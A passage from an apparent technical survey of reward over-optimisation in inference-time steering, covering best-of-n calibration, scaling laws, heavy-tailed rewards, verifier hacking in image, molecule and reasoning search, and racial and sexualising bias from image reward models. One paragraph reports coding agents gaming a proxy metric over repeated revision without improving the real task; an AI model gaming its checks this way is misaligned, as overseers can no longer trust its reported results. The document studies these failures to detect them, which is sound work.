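3. For a trial strength, calculate how fast the average true value changes as the strength increases. For best-of-n this slope is the integral of v(u) · (1 + n · log u) · u^(n−1), where v(u) is the true value at percentile u.
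4. Adjust the strength until the slope is zero, and round n to a whole number.

In the 95 per cent example, the slope is zero at n ≈ 3.94, which rounds to the correct answer, 4. The procedure only reweights outputs already scored, so trying another strength requires no new generation. For soft best-of-n, the slope is the average covariance between true value and percentile among the candidates. A zero slope can also mark a minimum, so it helps to check the true value on both sides.

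Khalaf and colleagues tested the idea on 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. They treated one reward model's scores as the true value and built a faulty reward by reversing the order of the top-scoring summaries. Best-of-n and best-of-Poisson both raised the true value at first and then lowered it. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5 per cent, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10 per cent once there were about 50 or more candidates.

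The reversal guarantees over-optimisation, so a second experiment used reward models whose errors came from training. Khalaf and colleagues trained small models, with 44 million parameters, to imitate AlpacaRM, a larger reward model that stood in for the true objective. The training sets contained 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs, and in half of the runs they flipped 25 per cent of the labels. They applied the steering methods to 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. Over-optimisation was more pronounced with flipped labels and with less data. Where it occurred, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached the same peak as best-of-n and then stayed almost flat. In some runs the true value fell from the start, so the best setting was no steering. The researchers apparently chose each strength using the same prompts on which they reported the results, so those strengths may do worse on new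 prompts.

### Where the true scores come from

HedgeTune needs scores from the true objective, but people use a reward because they don't have those scores. Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge this as a main limitation. They argue that calibration happens only once and on a sample, so a team can use a judge that would be too slow or expensive to run on every output, such as a larger reward model or a language model. They add that an ordinary search over settings can find a good strength when only preference data are available. But their own search measured success with AlpacaRM, so it doesn't show how to find a good strength without true scores.

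Calibrating the strength against an expensive judge works if the judge is closer to the true objective than the reward is. If the two share a bias, the calibration won't correct for it, and the chosen strength may be far too high. Wang and colleagues point to a better case, tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with reference solutions. Their target distribution is proportional to p(x)^α · exp(β · r(x)), and they calibrate α as well as the strength β. Setting α above 1 favours outputs that are likely under the base model. β can even be negative if higher rewards go with worse outputs in the calibration sample.

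When people supply the true scores, a random sample of outputs may miss rare faults. If one output in a thousand is faulty, a random sample of 1,000 contains no faulty output 37 per cent of the time. The true value in that sample would rise all the way to the top of the ranking, and HedgeTune would recommend far more than 31 candidates. Running the reward takes little compute, so it makes sense to score many outputs and have people judge mainly the highest-scoring ones, with weights to correct for the uneven sampling.

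*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu et al., 2026) tested soft selection and calibration separately on simulated robots. The base model proposes several short movements, a second simulator predicts the result of each, and the robot carries out the one with the highest score for safety and progress. The researchers put known errors into the second simulator, for instance by making the arm respond too strongly to commands.

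They observed the winner's curse directly. In one analysis, they allowed only movements that the faulty simulator predicted to be safe. Even so, the number of unsafe decisions rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. A stricter safety rule can't remove these cases if it relies on the same predictions.

Over all 60 tasks, however, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the share of safely completed tasks from 43.8 to 47.0 per cent, compared with 49.8 per cent for an accurate simulator. The sharp declines came in particular tasks, such as handing over a can of soda, where safe completion fell from 50 per cent with 5 candidates to 10 per cent with 75, though each figure rests on only ten attempts. An average over many tasks can therefore hide over-optimisation in a few.

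Soft selection with 75 candidates gave modest gains:

| Error in the simulator | Best-of-75 | Soft best-of-75 | Inverse temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 16 |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 8 |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 2 |

The best setting differed for each error, and Khattar and colleagues identified it from the results themselves. Two of the soft results are higher than the accurate simulator's 49.8 per cent. This may be chance, but the accurate simulator's score may also be an imperfect proxy for finishing the task, because it covers only the next five steps.

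With calibrated weights for the safety and progress scores, 43 of 50 attempts at one group of tasks succeeded safely, compared with 34 of 50 for soft selection with the original weights. Over 57 tasks that the researchers had not used for fitting, calibration raised safe completion only from 52.3 to 53.9 per cent when the arm responded too strongly, and lowered it when the arm responded too weakly. They conclude that calibration is "not a general fix".

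Another approach tries to avoid using true scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal signals on typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, so the method subtracts its error, multiplied by a weight, from the reward. The experiments used a language model with 3 billion parameters on questions with checkable answers, so the results could be measured against a true objective. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

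| Test | Reward alone, best n | Reward alone, n = 512 | Reward and penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduces the decline, although the network learned only from GSM8K questions. But on two of the three tests, the penalty alone did better than the penalty with the reward, so the reward did harm there. The penalty's weight also has to be chosen. On GSM8K at n = 512, accuracy ranged from 72.5 per cent at a weight of 0.2 to 81.0 per cent at 0.8, and finding the better value required correct answers. So the method still needs true scores, but to set the penalty's weight instead of the steering strength.

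### Scaling laws

By 2022 people had often seen over-optimisation but rarely measured it, because measuring it reliably takes a huge number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They steered by the smaller models and measured the results with the gold model.

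With d = √KL, the gold score relative to the base model's average was approximately

d · (α − β · d) for best-of-n,

d · (α − β · log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where KL = α²/(4β²), so halving β quadruples the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and the formula then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. For best-of-n, larger reward models had higher α and lower β, and both changed smoothly with size.

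They also found that reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same point, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for another. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning made training settle earlier but didn't improve the gold score at a given KL, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Later work has confirmed the rise and fall with other models, and Yu and colleagues' figures confirm it with answers that are actually right or wrong. The main addition concerns data. Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped but could not find a clean formula for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

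√( min( log M, K ) ),

where M is the number of preference comparisons and K is the KL budget. While K is small, more steering brings more gain, as in the older law. Once K exceeds about log M, the data can't support further gains, and extra steering only risks over-optimisation.

They tested the data part of the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gain, log M explained 99.0 per cent, and √M explained 80.3 per cent. The difference between the two logarithmic forms is too small to show which is right, but √(log M) fitted better for the larger reward models.

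For best-of-n, KL is close to log n − 1 when n is large. The upper and lower bounds that Aouad and colleagues prove therefore suggest that the useful number of candidates grows between √M and M, so ten times as much preference data would support between about three and ten times as many candidates. The bounds assume that true values follow a bell curve, and the experiments again used a model in place of people. Gao and colleagues had noted that such a set-up misses any gap between what raters choose and what people really want.

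### Why a small KL divergence does not guarantee safety

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that no KL budget, meaning a limit on the amount of steering, is safe for every reward, although scaling laws encourage the idea of a safe budget. The problem arises when the reward is heavy-tailed, which means that the probability of very high scores falls more slowly than any exponential. Then, for any target average reward and any KL limit above zero, however small, some distribution exceeds the target while staying below the limit.

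The construction gives a little extra probability to the most extreme scores. If the chance of a score above x is 1/x³ for x of at least 1, scores above one million have probability 10⁻¹⁸ under the base model. Raising this to one in 10,000, and leaving the distribution otherwise unchanged, increases the average score by about 150 points. The KL divergence is only about 0.003 nats, compared with 0.19 nats for best-of-2. Yet 9,999 outputs in 10,000 still score in the base model's ordinary range. If the extreme scores are errors, the average true value has hardly changed, and the only outputs made more likely are those with the largest reward errors.

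With a heavy-tailed reward, the constant Z is infinite for every λ above zero, so the reward-tilted distribution doesn't exist. A real model has finitely many outputs, which keeps Z finite, but a few extreme scores can dominate it. Best-of-n is safer because it can raise an output's probability to at most n times its base probability, but it doesn't avoid the problem entirely. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then the average true value of outputs scoring above a threshold returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises.

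Their tests found no clear sign of heavy tails in current rewards. They scored 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat, a language model, with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. A search for high-scoring strings also found nothing useful to exploit. Producing the best string 1 per cent of the time would take about 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. But they tested only two reward models, and their search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

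Kwa and colleagues prove that light-tailed errors don't cause over-optimisation if they are independent of the true value, yet Gao and colleagues observed over-optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably aren't independent, so that outputs with large errors also tend to be bad. The same is true in the 95 per cent example, where the errors are never larger than 1, and so have no heavy tail, but all fall on worthless outputs.

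A different measure of distance gives a stronger guarantee. Let q be the steered distribution and p the base model's, and define C as the average of (q/p)² over the base model's outputs. If ε is now the reward's root-mean-square error on those outputs, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the reward overstates the steered model's average true value by at most √C · ε. For best-of-n, C = n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2, so with ε = 0.1 and n = 16 the overstatement is at most 0.29. In the heavy-tailed example, C is about 10¹⁰ even though the KL divergence is small.

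Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, base a steering method on the χ² divergence, which equals C − 1. They prove that best-of-n can get worse once n passes a critical value, while their method, which accepts or rejects candidates under a χ² penalty, doesn't get worse as n grows. Someone still has to choose the weight of the penalty. Yu and colleagues consider the method too cautious in practice, because it treats unusually good answers like any other unusual answers.

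## Recognising over-optimisation in the samples

A steering strength calibrated on a limited set of prompts may be too high for the prompts people use later, and the team has to find that out from the steered samples. The reward can't show whether the strength is too high, because under best-of-n the winning score rises with n for any scoring function, even one that assigns scores at random.

### A checking procedure

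The check has four steps:

1. Generate samples without steering and then at several strengths, using the same prompts and, where possible, the same starting noise. Go well past the planned strength.
2. Plot the average reward against the strength, together with some held-out measures. At least one of these should aim at the same objective as the reward but come from other data and another pretrained model.
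3. At each strength, measure fidelity (how closely the samples resemble real examples or the base model's ordinary outputs), prompt adherence and diversity.
4. Ask people to compare the highest-scoring samples with unsteered ones for the same prompts, without telling them which are which.

Best-of-n can be tested at many values of n with a single batch of images, whereas other steering methods need new samples at each strength. In *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025) generated 500 images for each of 200 prompts with Infinity-2B, an image generator that produces tokens much as a language model does. To simulate a search over n images, they drew n at random from the 500 and kept the highest score. That score grew roughly linearly with log n for all three rewards they tried. Recording the selected images' held-out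 scores too takes little extra work.

Detecting a small decline takes many samples. If the share of images that match the prompt falls from 80 to 75 per cent, a team needs about 1,100 images at each strength to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5 per cent significance level. It needs somewhat fewer if it compares images made from the same prompt and noise.

*Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) measures diversity with the Vendi score, exp(−Σ wᵢ log wᵢ), where the weights wᵢ are the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities between the images, scaled to add up to 1. The weights are roughly the shares of the images in each distinct group. Eight images in two equal groups of identical pictures score 2, while seven copies of one picture plus one different picture score about 1.5. Some loss of diversity is normal, since even exact steering keeps only a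 third of the variance in the bell-curve case at s = 1. It is therefore useful to compare the samples' diversity with that of best-of-n using the same reward, run until it reaches about the same average reward.

People should look at the highest-scoring samples because the faults that steering amplifies are concentrated there. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends reading the 20 highest-reward answers and looking for shared features, such as an opening compliment or bullet points everywhere. Twenty answers have an 88 per cent chance of including a fault that occurs in one top answer in ten, but only an 18 per cent chance if it occurs in one in a hundred. The guide also suggests tracking answer length and the number of distinct three-word phrases, because a reward often favours long answers and repetition.

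That advice is for training, and one item doesn't apply to sampling. The guide treats a KL divergence above 15 as a warning, but best-of-n would reach 15 nats only with about nine million candidates, so it can go badly wrong well below that threshold.

The table lists what the sweep may show, the likely fault, and a way to confirm it.

| Pattern as the strength rises | Likely fault | Next test |
|---|---|---|
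| Held-out measures rise with the reward, then fall | The strength is past the hacking threshold | Compare samples from before and after the peak |
| One measure falls from the start while others rise | The reward has a missing term | Check whether the reward depends on that property at all |
| The reward rises, but nothing else changes and people see no difference | The sampler exploits invisible details | Compress the images slightly and score them again |
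| The reward jumps and then stays flat | The reward no longer separates the candidates | Count ties at the top and try another reward |
| Each sample looks good, but they resemble one another | The sampler over-concentrates, or the reward has a narrow taste | Run best-of-n with the same reward |
| Samples match neither the request nor the base model's usual output | The sampler has gone where the reward is unreliable | Select among ordinary samples instead |

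These signs suggest a cause but don't prove it, because two different faults can produce the same curve. The best way to separate them is to change one part at a time. If the damage disappears when the sampler changes but the reward stays the same, as it did when Kim and colleagues replaced Universal Guidance with their own method, the sampler is at least partly at fault.

The third row covers invisible changes to a sample that gradient guidance can make to raise the reward. *Reward Sharpness Aware Fine Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) studies the same problem in training and compares it to adversarial attacks on image classifiers. Compressing the sample slightly should remove most of the reward gained this way, while leaving a real improvement nearly intact.

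The test in the fourth row is for ties, which are common when the reward is a vision-language model that gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10. Rawal and colleagues found tied top scores for over 80 per cent of prompts. For roughly 30 per cent of prompts, 20 or more images shared the top score, so the choice among them was effectively random.

### When one score both selects and judges

Selecting images by the same score used to report the result inflates the result. Rawal and colleagues measured this inflation by generating many low-compute drafts with Wan 2.1, an image and video model, finishing the draft that one score ranked best, and judging the finished image by the same score or a different one. When the two scores were the same, the improvement over no selection was 270 per cent for ImageReward, 40 per cent for HPSv3 and 26 per cent for VQAScore, which is the probability a vision-language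 model assigns to the image fitting the prompt. Selecting with general vision-language models improved all three scores by 6 to 14 per cent.

The 270 per cent rise exaggerates the problem, because a preference score has no natural zero and ImageReward happened to start at a low 0.33. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, which averages about zero on ImageReward, such a percentage would be meaningless. The raw values are more informative. ImageReward rose to about 1.22 when it was used to select the images, but only to about 0.65 when HPSv3 was the selector and 0.59 when VQAScore was. It also reached 1.22 within the first batch of candidates and then stayed flat for the rest of a five-minute search. Rawal and colleagues saw the images selected with ImageReward converge on a narrow style whatever the prompt.

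A second score helps only as far as its errors differ from the reward's. Let X be the true value, Z the reward's error and Z′ the error of the held-out measure, all following bell curves, with X independent of both errors. Of every point by which the winner's reward exceeds the average, the held-out measure confirms

(Var(X) + Cov(Z, Z′)) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

Suppose all three variances are equal, so that half of the apparent gain is real. If the two errors are unrelated, the held-out measure correctly shows half. If their correlation is 0.5, it shows three quarters, and if the two scores are identical, it shows the whole gain.

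Checking one preference model with another is common but gives limited assurance. For example, the experiments in *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (2026) steer images by ImageReward, HPSv2 or PickScore and re-score the results with other reward models. This would expose a quirk of one model, but not any bias toward glossy pictures that all three learned from similar raters.

### Verifier hacking

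In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "verifier hacking" for a search that fits the biases of its verifier, the score that guides it. For each of 200 varied prompts, they generated 96 images with FLUX.1 and kept the one with the highest score. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model, then graded the results from 0 to 100 on five qualities, including accuracy to the prompt.

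| Reward used for selection | Aesthetic score | CLIP score | ImageReward | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| CLIP score | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |

Selecting images for either their looks or their match to the text lowered the other by only about 2 per cent, and the overall grade still went up. Ma and colleagues explain that selection never leaves the base model's distribution, so the individual images stay sound.

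The aesthetic reward did worse on a second benchmark, which tests whether colours, shapes and textures follow the prompt. It lowered the texture score from 0.63 to 0.58, while ImageReward raised it to 0.74. Whether that makes the aesthetic predictor a faulty reward again depends on the written objective.

Riise and colleagues found the same conflict in Infinity-2B and searched more intensively. Their strongest method, beam search, keeps several partly generated images and extends the best of them at each stage. With 390 images per prompt and the aesthetic predictor as the reward, it raised the aesthetic score from 6.06 to 7.75 but lowered the CLIP score from 0.71 to 0.67. Searching on the CLIP score itself raised that score by 0.15, so the loss was about a quarter of the possible gain.

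Their results for plain best-of-n show why a sweep must include unsteered samples. With the aesthetic reward, the CLIP score fell from 0.71 without selection to 0.68 when selecting from 54 images and 0.67 from 390, while ImageReward fell from 0.94 to 0.88 and then 0.87. A team whose plot started at 54 images would see two nearly flat lines and conclude that steering did no harm.

Selection can also make a set of images less varied, even when each image looks fine. In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues generated pictures of ImageNet classes, which are categories from a large collection of labelled photographs, and kept those that a classifier recognised with the most confidence. The pictures became easier to recognise but increasingly alike, which scoring images one at a time cannot detect. Searching close to one starting noise, instead of over all possible noise, reduced the loss of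 variety somewhat.

### Images that only the reward accepts

The losses are larger when steering uses gradients and the request is far from what the base model would produce. *When Inference-Time Reward Steering Hacks the Reward* examines 50 pairs of ImageNet classes. For each pair, the base model was set to produce one class while HPSv2, a preference model, steered the image towards a prompt naming the other. The pairs ranged from similar to very different, measured by the distance between the CLIP embeddings of their names.

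Steering worked for similar classes. When the base model was set to pandas and the prompt asked for a lion, a classifier not used in the steering gave "lion" a probability of 0.81. Beyond a certain distance between the classes, the steered images still scored 0.34 on HPSv2, close to the score of images whose class and prompt matched, but two held-out classifiers gave the requested class a probability of only about 0.14. ImageReward scored these images −0.71 on average, compared with +0.30 for matched ones.

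The images were also far from both classes according to DINOv2, a network that represents images by their visual features. If the base model had ignored the reward, the images would have looked like ordinary examples of its own class, so steering must have pushed them towards something that scored well on the reward but that the other networks recognised as neither animal. The same pattern appeared when PickScore was the steering reward, so the flaw isn't peculiar to HPSv2. Adding a classifier's judgement to the reward preserved the class better but lowered the steering score somewhat, which the researchers describe as a trade-off rather than a fix.

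They also warn that all four checks use networks with similar CLIP-style pretraining, and that the study covers only one generative set-up. The similarity matters most when the checks find no problem, because checks that shared the reward's errors would tend to give good scores to the images the reward scored well. That did not happen here. Still, four similar networks provide less evidence than four independent ones. None of the checks was a human judgement, and all four might give a poor score to an unusual picture that people would accept.

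### Molecules, proteins and DNA

Chemists can't judge a molecule at a glance as they could a picture, so held-out measures matter more. *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (Guo and Schwaller, 2024) used Saturn, a language model that writes molecules as text, to find molecules with good docking scores against a protein called ClpP. Saturn is trained by reinforcement learning rather than steered at sampling time. After 10,000 docking runs, its best scores were about as good as those other methods had reached with up to 400,000, but the molecules with those scores were heavy, greasy and unlike real drugs. Greasy molecules tend to stick to many proteins and dissolve badly, and docking scores measure neither problem.

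Guo and Schwaller then put more of the desired properties into the reward. In the table, drug-likeness is QED, a score from 0 to 1. The last column gives the share of molecules for which AiZynthFinder, a synthesis-planning program, found a route. The ranges cover four earlier methods in the first row and four versions of Saturn in each other row.

| Reward | Molecular weight | Drug-likeness | Synthesis route found |
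|---|---|---|---|
| Docking only | 458–549 | 0.22–0.45 | 0–65% |
| Docking and synthesis route | 408–442 | 0.36–0.52 | 77–90% |
| Docking, route, drug-likeness and simplicity | 368–383 | 0.67–0.79 | 82–91% |

A common guideline for drugs taken by mouth is a molecular weight below 500 daltons. The rows are only roughly comparable, because the first row covers each method's best few hundred molecules, while the last covers only four to seven clearly different molecules per run.

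The added properties also stop being held-out measures once they are part of the reward. High drug-likeness in the last row shows that the optimisation worked, but it is no longer independent evidence of a good molecule. Guo and Schwaller stress that a planned route doesn't guarantee that chemists can make the compound. They cite a project in which the supplier made 58 of the 70 compounds ordered, which were designed from known reactions. Laboratory results like this provide a check that optimising against the program cannot inflate.

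For proteins and DNA, designers often use an oracle, a network trained on laboratory measurements that predicts the result for a new sequence. *Overconfident Oracles* (Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) studied an oracle for short stretches of DNA that influence how much protein a cell makes. The oracle had learned from about 260,000 of the 280,000 measured sequences in the dataset. Each sequence was 50 letters long, so the dataset covered a tiny fraction of the 4⁵⁰ possible sequences. The highest measured value was 0.73, but the oracle predicted 0.78 and 0.86 for two sequences that each repeated a single letter. Any method that searched hard enough for a high prediction could end up producing such sequences.

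To measure such errors directly, they used a smaller problem for which laboratories have measured all 65,536 possible sequences. They trained an oracle on 1 per cent of them and compared its predictions with the measurements for the rest. It made large errors on the sequences with the lowest true values and on those with the highest, which are the ones a designer is looking for.

Surana and colleagues then compared 12 design methods by the oracle score of their best sequence. For a fluorescent protein, retraining the same oracle from five random starts put three different methods in first place, and changing the oracle's architecture moved one method from first to tenth. A ranking that changes this much with details unrelated to biology reflects the oracle more than the designs.

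On the DNA task, one method ranked first with all five oracles, yet fewer than 30 per cent of its sequences passed a set of plausibility checks. The oracles were trained on the same data and probably shared the same errors, so agreement among retrained versions of a reward is weak evidence that a result is reliable.

The plausibility checks for DNA measure the mix of letters, the proportion of G and C, and the longest run of one repeated letter. Those for proteins measure five properties, including weight and predicted stability. A sequence passes if each value falls within the middle 99 per cent of a reference collection. If the measures were independent, about 97 per cent of ordinary DNA sequences and 95 per cent of ordinary proteins would pass, so a rate below 30 per cent means that the method is mostly producing sequences unlike those in the reference collection. A pass shows much less,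 because a sequence can have an ordinary mix of letters and still do nothing useful.

### Searching over reasoning steps

Some text tasks have a better held-out measure, because a question with a known answer makes the true objective easy to score. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) tested beam search over reasoning steps on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. With a beam width of k, the program keeps k unfinished answers, writes k possible next steps for each, and keeps the best k of the k² candidates.

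The experiment used the same search on three language models with two different rewards. One was the model's own confidence in its text, which needs no extra training. The other was a process reward model trained to judge each step. The table shows how the percentage of correct answers changed from a single sample to a beam width of 4.

| Language model | Own confidence | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|
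| Qwen | about 0 | +3.4 |
| Llama | −5.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral | −3.9 | +8.9 |

The losses are less certain than the gains. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the standard error for Llama with its own confidence was 3.4 points at width 4, so a drop of 5.4 could be partly due to chance.

Dalal and colleagues explain the difference by the amount of noise in the score. Let Δ be the gap in quality between a correct step and a wrong one, and σ the standard deviation of the score's error. Their estimate of the largest useful number of candidates is

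1 + exp(Δ² / (2σ²)),

which gives about 3 candidates when Δ = σ, 8 when Δ = 2σ and 91 when Δ = 3σ. The derivation assumes that exactly one candidate is correct however many the model writes. If a fixed share of candidates is correct instead, independent, normally distributed noise can't make a larger pool worse in a single selection, for the same reason that it didn't in the winner's-curse calculation. If the losses are real, they therefore suggest that the model's confidence is biased as well as noisy, and tends to favour fluent steps that are wrong.

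Errors in a step-by-step search also compound, because the program can't recover a good line of reasoning once it has dropped it. If each step has a 5 per cent chance of eliminating the last correct line, only 36 per cent of searches still have one after 20 steps. In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) prove a related result for process reward models, whose scores are least reliable early in an answer. They cite several studies in which this kind of search did worse than best-of-n, which scores only finished answers, and one in which the gap grew with the number of steps. Dalal and colleagues measured their gains against a single sample, so their results don't show whether their method beats best-of-n.

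Joo and Klabjan's remedy keeps some dissimilar lines of reasoning instead of only the highest-scoring ones. It improved on ordinary search by 17 to 35 per cent on average and did better in 14 of 16 settings. Because it uses the same scores more cautiously, these gains suggest that ordinary search relied on them too heavily. Anyone running such a search can make a similar check by comparing it with best-of-n, using the same reward and computing time. If best-of-n does better, the scores for unfinished answers are probably misleading.

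Results should also be split by difficulty, because an average dominated by hard questions would hide a loss of accuracy on simple ones. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing the Broken Compass*, found that reward models can lower accuracy on simple questions, and that they separate right answers from wrong ones less well as the number of samples grows.

### Repeated revision

A language model can also steer its own output by drafting, scoring and revising it, sometimes over many rounds. If the same model writes and judges, it can learn from the conversation what its own judgements favour. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes how the internal scores then become inflated and drift away from the real aim. This is the same-metric problem, but here each round of revision starts from the output that the last round favoured.

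An earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026) reports results for coding agents, language models that write and run programs, which repeatedly revised their code to improve an easily computed proxy for performance. The proxy improved without any gain on the real task in 73.8 per cent of the optimisation runs on code for graphics processors and 46.8 per cent of those on algorithm problems. The share of such cases rose from 26.4 per cent at 10 rounds of revision to 57.8 per cent at 100.

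The number of rounds is therefore a steering strength that a team can sweep like any other. The team should save the output every few rounds and run the realistic test on each saved version, not only the last. It should check any sudden jump in the proxy measure immediately, since either a real improvement or a newly found loophole can cause one. *SpecBench* used such jumps to trigger a step in which the agent criticised its own work.

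Some systems revise the standing instructions that a model receives before every task, instead of a single answer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares optimising a model's weights, the choice among its outputs and these instructions. It finds that distance from the base model alone isn't enough to rank the three by risk, because much depends on where the scoring error lies. Turning off the reward ends best-of-n selection immediately, but instructions revised against a faulty score stay in use until someone restores the old ones.

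## Checking steered samples for social bias

Steering can change who appears in a set of images without making any of the images worse. Suppose the prompt "photo of a doctor" produces a Black woman without steering, and a White man with steering, in a sharper image that fits the prompt equally well. The steered image would pass the checks for over-optimisation. It would probably also pass held-out preference models, because they were trained on ratings from similar people and may share the bias. An evaluator can detect the change by generating many images from the same starting noise with and without the reward, then comparing the apparent race and gender of the people in the two sets.

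Abdel Magid and colleagues, at Princeton and Harvard, made this comparison for five common rewards: PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, CLIP and the LAION aesthetic predictor.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers steered with ReNO, a form of noise optimisation, adjusting the starting noise 100 times per image. They used SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a fast version of PixArt-α, three image models that each turn noise into an image in a single step.

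The researchers also ran two controls, one of which replaced the reward with Incompression, a formula that measures only how much fine detail an image contains. The paper's main text describes it as rewarding detail, while the supplement's formula rewards smoothness, but neither version depends on who is in the picture. If the people change under this formula, the likely causes are the disturbance of the noise and errors in labelling the people. The researchers warn that even this formula may favour some visual features.

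The other control reversed the sign of each reward, so the optimisation lowered the score. This should disturb the noise about as much as ordinary steering does, but in the opposite direction. A shift that appears in both runs probably doesn't come from the reward's preferences.

The prompts came in two sets. The first stated the person's gender and often their race, as in "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike", to test whether the same reward treats stated groups differently. It combined two genders, six racial or ethnic groups and 35 everyday situations, for a total of 504 combinations including shorter versions. The second set gave one of 15 occupations and a setting, as in "photo of a doctor working in a hospital", to test whether steering changes the person shown when the prompt doesn't specify gender or race.

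### Sexualised images

For the prompts with stated demographics, a classifier graded each image's "not safe for work" content as neutral, low, medium or high, both before and after steering. The researchers counted every image graded above neutral. They also measured skin exposure, the share of the visible person (body, face, hair and clothes) that is bare skin below the face.

PickScore had the largest effect, raising the rate of sexualised images by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. It also raised skin exposure 2.3 times as much for women as for men. PickScore with PixArt-α produced the largest increase of any pairing of reward and image model, at 25 points. ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor also raised the rate of sexualised images more for women than for men when used with SD-Turbo. In the published examples, people lose clothes or take up sexualised poses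 as the optimisation proceeds.

Measuring prompt adherence would miss most of this bias, because an image can fit the prompt "a woman holding a book" whether or not the woman is dressed.

PickScore's training data may be part of the cause. The data came from anonymous users of a web application, who typed their own prompts, and an earlier audit found child sexual abuse material in it. Abdel Magid and colleagues did not test this explanation, for example by retraining the reward on filtered data.

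### Changes of race and gender

Given only an occupation prompt such as "photo of a doctor", the image models rarely depict people from some groups, so there would be few pictures of them to steer. The researchers therefore used FLUX.1 to make three reference pictures for each of 120 combinations of race, gender and occupation, with explicit prompts such as "photo of an Asian female doctor". They then adjusted the starting noise until one of the fast models produced a similar picture from the plain prompt, and started steering from that noise. This resembles a common use, in which someone wants to improve a picture without changing the person in it.

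The researchers labeled the generated people using portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had reported their own race and gender. They ran the portraits through CLIP's image network and averaged the results for each of eight groups (Asian, Black, Latino and White, each female and male). They then gave each generated person the label of the group with the nearest average.

When the researchers steered by HPS, 89.2 per cent of non-White subjects became White, compared with 76.1 per cent for ImageReward and 36.2 per cent for CLIP. These are unweighted averages of the rates for Asian, Black and Latino subjects. The table compares them with the controls, and its other figures are calculated from the transition rates and group sizes that Abdel Magid and colleagues published. Before steering, the classifier labelled the person as White in 62 per cent of the 1,800 pictures.

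| Reward | Non-White became White | Same, with the reward reversed | White share of all pictures after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% | 25.4% | 95% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% | 30.4% | 90% |
| CLIP | 36.2% | 13.9% | 67% |
| PickScore | 21.0% | 23.6% | 54% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 19.9% | 27.4% | 44% |
| Incompression (neutral) | 19.6% | 10.5% | 61% |

The neutral formula also turned about a fifth of non-White subjects White, so the headline figures are better compared with that rate than with zero. Most of that fifth is probably borderline faces whose label flips when the picture changes a little. The neutral formula changed slightly more pictures from White to non-White, so the overall White share barely changed, whereas HPS and ImageReward moved pictures almost entirely in one direction.

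The reversed runs help to rule out the possibility that disturbing the noise simply returned the model to its usual output, since the search had found unusual noise that gave a non-White person where the model would normally have drawn a White one. If that explained the HPS result, reversing HPS should have turned a similar share of non-White subjects White, but only 25 per cent became White. Reversing HPS also moved 31 per cent of White subjects to another group, compared with 5 per cent for the reversed neutral formula. The HPS score therefore does seem to depend on race. The controls are less clear for ImageReward, because 30 per cent of non-White subjects became White even when the reward was reversed. A return to the model's usual output may account for some of the 76 per cent.

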